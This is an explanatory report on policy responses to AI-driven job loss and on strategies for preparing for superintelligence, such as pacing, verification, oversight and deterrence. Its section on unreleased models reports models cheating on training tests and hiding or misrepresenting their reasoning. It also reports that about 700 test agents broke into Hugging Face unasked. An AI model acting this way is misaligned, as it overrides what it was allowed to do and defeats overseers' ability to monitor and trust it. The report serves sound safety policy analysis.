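Longer unemployment benefits give people time to look for a suitable job. According to the studies Anthropic cites, extended benefits did little to discourage job searches during the 2008 recession or the pandemic, and they helped families keep up essential spending. If American unemployment reached 10%, about 17 million people would be out of work, and paying each of them $450 a week would cost about $400 billion a year.

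Many US states would struggle to deliver the money. During the pandemic, their old computer systems took months to handle emergency benefit extensions and paid out billions of dollars wrongly. Anthropic wants the systems repaired now and benefits extended automatically when unemployment rises. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* similarly proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand once disruption passes a set threshold.

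These schemes suit layoffs better than the drop in hiring of young people that AI seems to have caused so far. Someone who has never had a job has no previous wage to insure and usually can't claim unemployment benefit. Graduates who go back to university or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a trigger based on the unemployment rate could also take effect late. Anthropic would therefore also watch wages and the share of people in the labour force. At around 10% unemployment, it would also pay people who have searched for a first job for some time without finding one.

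### Shorter working hours

OpenAI wants firms to share the gains from AI with their staff through better pay, better benefits or fewer hours. Its April 2026 policy paper proposes pilots of a 32-hour week, The Next Web (2026) reports.

In the best-known trial of a shorter working week, 61 British organisations with about 2,900 employees cut hours for six months in 2022 without cutting pay. Staff reported less stress, revenue held up and most of the organisations kept the shorter week. But the organisations had volunteered, perhaps because they expected a shorter week to suit them, and there was no comparison group, so the results may not hold for other employers.

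Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25%. A firm can afford that if its staff produce 25% more per hour, as a clerk who answers queries in half the time with AI's help easily would. But the staff would then get the same work done in 32 hours, so the firm wouldn't need to hire anyone, and the shorter week would protect existing jobs without creating new ones. If output per hour rises by less than 25%, the higher cost gives the firm another reason to automate.

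In Korinek and Suh's model, shorter hours can raise workers' weekly pay, depending on how many tasks machines can do. If machines can do 80% of tasks and all workers cut their hours by a fifth, labour becomes scarcer and the hourly wage rises by 30%. Weekly pay rises by about 4%, although output falls by about 9%. At 70% automation, the same cut raises the hourly wage by only 16%, so weekly pay falls. Once machines can do everything, making labour scarcer doesn't raise the hourly wage, so people who work a fifth less earn a fifth less.

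### Guaranteed income

A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment with no requirement to work. If everyone receives it, it is called universal basic income. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed universal basic income in June 2026 as one possible response if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. According to Fortune (2026), he suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets. Anthropic also committed $200 million to research trials and evaluations of economic policies.

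Three of the largest trials give an idea of how such payments affect work.

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, from 2020 | 1,000 people on low incomes; another 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison | $1,000 a month | Three years | One to two hours less a week |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | Two years | About six more days of work in the second year, though benefit rules also changed |
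| GiveDirectly, Kenya, from 2018 | More than 20,000 people in 195 villages | About $0.75 a day, or a lump sum | Two years or twelve | No overall fall after two years; some people left wage jobs to work for themselves |

Altman helped to fund the American trial. Its result is the least favourable of the three, but recipients worked one to two hours less a week, which is a small reduction given that the payment was large compared with what many of them earned.

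The trials measure whether people choose to work less when jobs are available. They can't show what happens when jobs are scarce for everyone, because the recipients were a tiny part of economies where nearly everyone else kept working. The money came from outside, so no government had to raise taxes, and employers and shops didn't have to change wages or prices. Most recipients also knew the payments would stop, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. The Kenyan trial is more informative about local economies because whole villages received money, but donors abroad still paid for it.

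The cost of giving every adult a regular payment is a bigger obstacle than the risk that people would work less. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national income and about three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. Each person would receive $12,000 a year, which is below the official poverty line for a single adult.

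The net cost would be lower, because someone on a high salary who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax adds nothing to it. Part of the payment could also replace existing benefits, though people who now receive more than $12,000 would then be worse off. If AI doubled national income, the same payments would fall from a tenth of it to a twentieth. The danger is that jobs disappear years before the growth arrives, or that the growth arrives and the government has no way to tax it.

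### Public funds and shares for citizens

Governments could also own shares in AI companies or help citizens do so. A government could hold its shares in a sovereign wealth fund, which is a pool of investments it owns. A scholar of these funds explains in Fortune (2026) that laws usually set how money goes in and when it can come out. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in such a fund since the 1970s and pays each resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

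In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger fund. His bill would require the leading AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a fund run by a seven-member commission. The fund would pay dividends to the public and put money into housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives estimates of $7 trillion for the fund and $1,000 a year for each person, from a 5% payout.

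OpenAI has reportedly discussed a smaller step, giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The Fulcrum estimates that if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta gave the same share, the total would be worth about $800 billion.

The table compares what these funds could pay if each distributed 5% of its value a year among 340 million Americans. The $850 billion valuation of OpenAI comes from Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

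| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $6 |
| 5% of the main AI companies | $800 billion | $118 |
| Half of the leading AI companies | $7 trillion | About $1,000 |

A fund would need about $65 trillion to pay every adult $1,000 a month. At today's values, even the Sanders fund would cover only about a ninth of those payments. It would get much closer to covering them all if AI companies earned most of the economy's income. Such a fund works a little like insurance, because its value should rise when AI causes wages to fall and people need the money.

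Prospect warns that the government could be taking shares in businesses that spend billions to collect millions. That would be a serious loss if the government bought the shares, but a much smaller one if the companies donated them. If the government forced companies to hand over shares, they or their shareholders could challenge the transfer on constitutional grounds, as congressional researchers warned in August, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

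The conflict of interest is harder to solve. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to the companies' profits. A government that depends on AI dividends has a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. The Sanders bill would give the government votes and board seats, and the commission could block decisions that harm the public. But the same commission would be responsible for the fund's value. The conflict would be smaller if the government held non-voting shares, managed separately from the agencies that regulate AI, or if the fund bought a small part of every large company instead of half of a few.

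Individual accounts avoid putting so many shares under one owner. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts with $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year above inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turns 18. Anthropic wants the accounts to be permanent, include working-age adults and hold shares in AI companies. It accepts that they grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, which is why it wants to start before the disruption is visible.

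### Moving taxes from labour to capital and AI

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so automation could reduce tax receipts just as more people need support. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but software and equipment at about 5%.

Suppose a firm pays an employee $100,000 a year, and the government collects $30,000 of it in income and payroll taxes. The firm replaces the employee with AI that costs $40,000 a year. Its profit rises by $60,000, and the AI company earns a $10,000 profit on the sale. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the two companies pay $14,700 in tax on those profits. The government loses $15,300 a year, before it pays the former employee any benefits. It might recover some of that later, when shareholders pay tax on their dividends or sell their shares.

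The government could fill the gap in several ways, and the choice matters more as AI gets cheaper. A levy on the firm's AI spending would have to be about 38% to raise $15,300. If the price of the AI then fell from $40,000 to $10,000, the same levy would raise only $3,800, while the firm's taxable profit would rise by another $30,000. Revenue from a tax on profits or capital gains would therefore hold up better than revenue from a percentage levy on AI spending. A levy on tokens, the units of text that models process, would not raise less just because prices fell, but it would charge a hospital's harmless summaries at the same rate as software that replaces a department. Firms could also avoid it by running free models on their own computers.

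PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports that OpenAI supports higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and taxes "related to automated labor", but that it gave no rates and did not explain how to collect them. Anthropic lists capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible responses if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that situation. Both companies are most precise about the measures that would cost them least, though Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share.

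Higher taxes on capital can drive investment abroad, and some of that investment would probably have raised wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment supports wages as automation spreads, as long as some tasks still require people. Under full automation, more machinery no longer raises wages. A government could therefore reasonably act now to remove the tax advantage that software has over workers, and prepare heavier taxes on capital for use only if labour's share of income falls a long way. To make those taxes harder to escape, it could tax owners where they live or companies where they sell.

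### What is law, and when would each measure help?

The children's accounts are the main new measure Congress has enacted. The Trump administration has also taken stakes in Intel and IBM, Stan reports. Since 2025, New York has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. In June, Trump's idea of public stakes in AI developers had no legal mechanism. In late August, IANS still described the Sanders fund as proposed legislation. Senator Mark Kelly has also proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for "lasting innovation and shared prosperity", according to his office. OpenAI calls its own ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

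| Measure | Position in the United States | While AI does routine work | If AI does nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Programmes exist; companies propose more | Helps if employers are hiring | Little use |
| Wage insurance | Lapsed for new cases; companies propose a wider scheme | Helps people who find worse-paid jobs | Little use without jobs |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Exist in recessions; automatic extension is a proposal | Helps people who lose jobs | Becomes a guaranteed income in practice |
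| Shorter hours | OpenAI proposes pilots | May protect jobs and pay | Gives people time but no income |
| Guaranteed income | Local trials only | Expensive for the number of people it rescues | Helps, if the government can tax AI's gains |
| Children's accounts | Law since 2025 | Too small to matter | Helps only if much larger |
| Public wealth fund | Proposals | Pays little | Could pay a lot if started early |
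| Taxes on capital or AI | Proposals | Slows the loss of revenue | Pays for most of the rest |

Anthropic warns that some measures from the first half of the table, those that tie support to employment, may help in a temporary slump but make matters worse if most people can no longer find work. It would therefore phase out some of these schemes and move long-term benefits towards the same amount for every recipient, instead of a share of each person's previous wage.

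Anthropic's framework uses unemployment as the signal for moving from one set of measures to the next. That works for benefits, which a government can raise within months if its computer systems can handle the change. But it works badly for funds and accounts, which need years to grow, and for taxes that companies will challenge in court.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own. Suppose an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with AI. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and the insurer and the AI company make their extra profit in the United States. An American wealth fund would pay nothing to the former call-centre workers.

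A country can tax the AI that its own people and firms use. Many governments already charge value-added tax on digital services from abroad and could apply it to AI subscriptions. But this would not help with the call centre, because its customer is in America. Special taxes on foreign technology companies can provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States. India had ended its levy on online advertising that April.

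A country with savings can buy shares in AI companies on the stock market. Norway's oil fund already owns a small part of most large listed companies, including American ones, so Norwegians will share in AI's profits even though Norway has no leading AI developer. Poor countries rarely have money to invest, and borrowing to buy shares would be risky if prices turned out to be a bubble. Poor countries would need rich countries or AI companies to share some of the gains, but none of the American proposals described here includes a payment to foreigners.

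Poor countries can still prepare to deliver help, whoever pays for it. Only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to figures cited by Anthropic, which recommends investing early in identity records and payment systems. In 2020 Togo's government sent emergency cash to hundreds of thousands of people through their mobile phones, which shows that a poor country can build such a system quickly, although Togo still needed money to send.

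## How could governments and AI companies prepare for superintelligence?

Governments and AI companies could slow AI development, supervise it more closely, make society harder to damage, deter rivals from racing, or settle in advance some of the difficult questions that superintelligence would raise. They have begun the easier measures. Nobody has yet agreed to a binding limit on how fast AI advances, though senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI now want one.

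| Strategy | What it assumes about timing | How it would work | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Dangerous AI may arrive before anyone can control it | Companies or countries limit training and AI research | Public statements, draft agreements, no binding limit |
| Oversight | Companies already have AI that outsiders need to know about | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and inspectors | State laws, and evaluators inside two companies |
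| Resilience | Works on any timeline | Better defences against cyberattacks, epidemics and other shocks | Partial programmes |
| Deterrence | States will notice when a rival gets close | Each threatens to sabotage the other's AI project | A published proposal |
| Wider readiness | Very fast change will follow powerful AI | Early rules on power, digital minds and space | Mostly research |

### Models that may be too dangerous to release

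In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

The sources gave two technical reasons. First, during reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at passing tests by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

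Some staff think these problems are fixable, and others want their companies to stop training new models. A third option is for the companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only products built with them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the report. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

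An attack in July supports Anthropic's point. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. The models were unreleased, so a rule that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack.

Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using one "heavily" in August to code, run agents and generate data. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber risks. A company can delay a product to its own disadvantage, but the delay does little to limit what the model could do inside the company. It also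 means that only a few thousand employees can use the most capable AI.

### Who wants to slow down, and by how much?

The broadest appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The two-line statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or decide when to lift it.

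The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for over two decades, also wants a ban. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still 20 years away. It supports a ban in either case because its argument depends on the state of safety research rather than on a date.

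Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous AI research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. They thought the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that later advances could weaken it and that governments lacked the will to sign it.

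The AI Futures Project wants a long delay rather than an open-ended ban. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed story about what governments should do, which the group stresses is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China jointly regulate AI and postpone it to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which AI advances quickly in the early 2030s, then stops at the level of a human genius in the mid-2030s while researchers work on alignment. Countries then put millions of these genius-level systems to work before anyone builds something smarter.

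The plan needs one to two years to develop technology for checking compliance. That fitted a 2030 deadline, but in November the group's forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues therefore called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. On their timeline, American developers would have to slow down before anyone could verify that China was doing the same.

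Amodei (2026) made the most prominent call for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, where he writes that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training.

He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

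1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act as agents, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He believes one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the risk. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

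White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the essay. Paul Christiano, who has warned of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, also called for a slowdown. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that the option exists, but takes no position on when to use them.

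### What would the limit be?

Companies can't keep to a shared limit until they agree how to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests using perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. He expects further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms. Developers would stop at an agreed level until they reached a stated safety milestone, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning.

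In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 12. If one divides the passage into 10 pieces and the other into 15, their scores per piece are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so comparing scores per piece would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

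Scoring models per character on the same text would remove this problem. A harder problem is that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Pachocki also proposes other measurements, but he hasn't yet turned them into a rule specific enough for a company to violate.

### How could anyone verify an agreement?

Most proposals rely on computer chips. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a policy brief, explains that frontier AI needs a great deal of computing power, and that governments could track where chips go or build controls into the chips themselves. Verification would then work roughly like this:

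1. Chip makers report what they produce and who buys it.
2. Owners keep large numbers of chips only at declared sites.
3. Inspectors compare the work each site reports with what its chips could have done.
4. Governments look for undeclared sites, for instance from electricity use and satellite images.

Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips, each able to do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days the site could do about 10^25 operations. If its records account for only 6 × 10^24, inspectors can ask what the chips were doing for the other 40% of the time. They could also rerun a sample of the recorded work to check that the records are accurate.

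*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. It puts the cost of Plan A's first verification equipment at less than $10 billion, and says checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

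Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If the world had 40 million leading AI chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 600,000, enough for a serious project. Kokotajlo responds that a secret project could not keep up with the open ones, which would have far more chips. That argument holds while the open projects keep advancing. If they have all stopped, a secret project only has to pass the level where they stopped, so a full pause needs stricter verification than a slowdown.

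Secret AI projects become harder to detect as better methods reduce the number of chips they need. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 four years later, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, and why Plan A assumes a window of only about ten years before projects become too small to track. Plan A also proposes making AI research public, which would help outsiders check it but could give a secret project the methods it needed.

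Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways for governments to verify some kinds of AI agreement. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because such rules face technical and political barriers. He also thinks research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk for the countries that sign them. That is a good reason to fund verification research even before deciding whether to slow AI development.

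### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to pacing AI development is that rivals would carry on. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department stopped using Claude in early 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Chinese developers may be harder to include. Axios also reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failed one category in a set of safety grades because they publish no safety framework. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China has dismissed the American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic".

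Katja Grace, writing on the AI Impacts blog, questions whether coordinating a pause would be so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and she doubts that they would fail if they met and decided to pause. She is probably right that the four could slow frontier AI development in the United States for some months. A longer pause would also need Meta, the Chinese developers and investors to cooperate.

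An article in Lawfare warns that courts might also rule a joint pause by the four illegal, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Congress could create an exemption, or the government could order the pause. Amodei likewise says that some useful forms of coordination need government support.

Limiting an agreement to democracies would make it easier to reach but leave out the most important rival. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that countries are less likely to accept rules they didn't help write, and proposes a United Nations process on verification that includes every country. This could prepare verification methods and build trust, but it would be slow with nearly 200 countries involved, and Amodei expects the danger within a year.

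Plan A addresses cheating by making progress reversible. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or the two could build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan specifies how governments would monitor each other and has no real procedures for making decisions. Monitoring equipment could not settle a disagreement over whether a new model was safe enough to allow.

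Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan also oversimplifies politics in both countries. In Friedman's view, an alarmed American president could not quickly compel companies, reorganise data centres and bind the country to a decade-long treaty, and AI could concentrate power further within China's party-state. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal might instead take over the AI companies. These political objections seem stronger than the technical ones because the plan needs governments to keep cooperating for ten years, through at least two American presidential elections.

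Delaying superintelligence could also mean that more people die. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, nearly 4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least four percentage points. MIRI would think a delay could easily do that, while someone who puts the total risk at 1% would reject the delay because it could reduce the risk by at most one point.

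Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if less capable AI could deliver many of the cures. Plan A depends on this, since it would put genius-level AI to work years before 2040.

### Oversight of developers

State laws already require the largest developers to disclose some of their safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, the kind of risk at issue in the Axios report.

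New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

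These laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but at July's rate OpenAI and Anthropic together earned that much about every five minutes. Damage to a company's reputation probably matters more than the fine. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) reports that in June Amodei argued transparency alone was no longer enough and called for binding regulation. The title of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) suggests he wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous system.

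A published framework also describes only what a company plans to do. Checking what it actually does requires someone with access inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

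OpenAI followed in November with agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its findings and has to accept some redactions. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from its November report on Anthropic. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, since no law requires it.

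Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they could still show the full reports to a few government officials with security clearance. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and such a law could include this condition.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. For example, a hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or a group of AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of attempts to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands, because models spread and become cheaper, and because a policy that relies on a few trusted developers fails if any one of them fails. Resilience also doesn't require anyone to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

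In cybersecurity, the main task is to give defenders the best tools early and help small organisations install fixes quickly. AI finds flaws faster than many organisations can repair them, so funding repairs may now do more good than funding the search for more flaws. Amodei wrote in June that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks that Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed.

Biological defences take longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, recommends stockpiling advanced protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. They warn that without such preparation, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. All three measures would also help against natural epidemics.

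Layers of defence can work well even if each is imperfect. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through all three. But the safeguards are not independent if a single flaw can defeat several of them. A capable attacker looks for such a flaw, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding one. Resilience therefore protects well against human misuse and AI of roughly today's abilities, but much less well against the system that MIRI fears.

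Governments also need staff who understand AI, and plans for using their expertise. Suppose a developer reports on a Friday evening that it has lost control of a group of agents. A state official would have to know whom to call, who can order a data centre to disconnect, and how to warn hospitals and power companies. Agreeing on this beforehand takes little effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest paying government experts in AI and information security more, changing hiring rules that reject skilled people who lack formal qualifications, and starting to train officials to use AI now.

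### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that countries won't trust one another. It argues that no great power would let a rival dominate it by building superintelligence. If one country came close, others would sabotage the project, first by spying and covert interference, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each country would therefore expect a bid for dominance to fail. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

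Under the strategy, governments would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and would strengthen their own economies and armed forces, partly by making more chips at home.

Deterrence is attractive if negotiations fail because it doesn't need a treaty. But nuclear deterrence worked partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) objects that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see. METR's staff studied Anthropic's research with the company's cooperation, and still could not say precisely how much the research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so its government might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

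Sabotage also destroys equipment more easily than knowledge, so a country could rebuild, probably in hidden or better-protected sites. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the strategy is supposed to prevent.

Supporters can reply that states have the motive and the means to sabotage one another with or without a written doctrine, so it is safer to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. That is a fair point, and it suggests deterrence would work best alongside verification. If countries declared their data centres and allowed inspections, each side would know what the other was doing, and the threat of sabotage would give both a reason to keep the agreement. Without inspections, fear of sabotage would encourage countries to hide their projects.

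### The wider list

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people who take superintelligence seriously focus too much on misaligned AI and engineered diseases. They list other challenges that would arise if a century of technological progress happened in a decade, and suggest early steps for many of them.

| Challenge | An example they give | A possible early step |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive technology | Insect-sized armed drones, one for each person on Earth, would fit in a large aircraft hangar | Invest in technologies that favour defence |
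| Concentrated power | An automated army obeys one leader | Design AI to refuse to help anyone seize power |
| Locked-in values | A regime keeps replacing its officials with copies of the same loyal AI | Agree on limits while nobody knows who will hold power |
| Digital minds | Companies create huge numbers of AIs that may have feelings | Study which protections would make sense |
| Space | One country claims most of the Solar System's resources | Restrict claims, at least temporarily |
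| Competitive pressure | The country that cuts most corners on safety gets ahead | International safety rules |
| Public reasoning | AI produces persuasive arguments for any falsehood | Build AI that checks facts and forecasts well |
| Abundance | New wealth goes to a few owners | Agree early to share the gains |

Concentrated power is the most urgent of these, because it doesn't require superintelligence. Obedient AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a dictator's orders. Developers must decide what their models should do when, for example, a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies to settle such cases in the written specifications for their models' behaviour. A specification helps only if the model follows it and outsiders can check that nobody has secretly made it loyal to a particular person or group.

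They also suggest that machine-learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Researchers would have to do this before AI can replace them. The 1,171 employees who signed the July statement show that many are willing to act together, although signing is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work.

Digital minds pose a harder problem, because nobody knows what would make an AI conscious. If AIs can suffer, companies might mistreat enormous numbers of them without knowing it. Rights could give AIs less reason to deceive people, but could also help them take power. If each AI had one vote, whoever ran the most copies could control elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore call for research on which rights would be desirable, rather than proposing a full set now. They would also consider modest rules, such as requiring that any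 sentient AI be able to say what it wants and refuse some tasks. This work is inexpensive, but it has no obvious end point, and companies that profit from obedient AI have little reason to support it.

They suggest rules for space that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the Solar System would need wide international consent. Few governments have strong interests in either issue yet, which should make agreement easier, and the rules would restrict no one if the trigger never came.

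Some solutions to one challenge make another worse. Putting all frontier development into a single project would end the race between companies, but it would give whoever ran the project extraordinary power. Keeping the strongest models inside AI companies, an option staff are now debating, would also concentrate power, though to a lesser degree.

### What could be ready in time?

The table gives rough estimates of when each measure could be in place if governments and companies started now. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, only the measures that take one year would be ready before it. If the expert panel is right about 2050, there would be time for all of them.

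| Could be in place within | Measure | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Safety plans and incident reports under the three state laws | Officials able to act on a report; a national law |
| One year | Evaluators inside every leading American developer | A legal requirement; full reports for regulators |
| One year | Temporary pacing by American developers | A shared measure, a trigger and protection from antitrust law |
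| One year | Emergency plans, and approved AI tools for officials | Clear authority to order a shutdown; new security and purchasing rules |
| Five years | Regular independent audits | Common standards and enough qualified auditors |
| Five years | An American–Chinese agreement with inspections | Willingness to negotiate, tested equipment and a way to settle disputes |
| Five years | Stockpiles of protective equipment and tracking of new pathogens | Steady funding |
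| Five years | First rules on resources in space | A treaty text that allows for very rapid growth |
| Fifteen years | Germ-killing light in most public buildings | Proof of long-term safety, and large-scale production |
| Fifteen years | Worldwide limits on the most dangerous AI | Ways to detect small, efficient projects |
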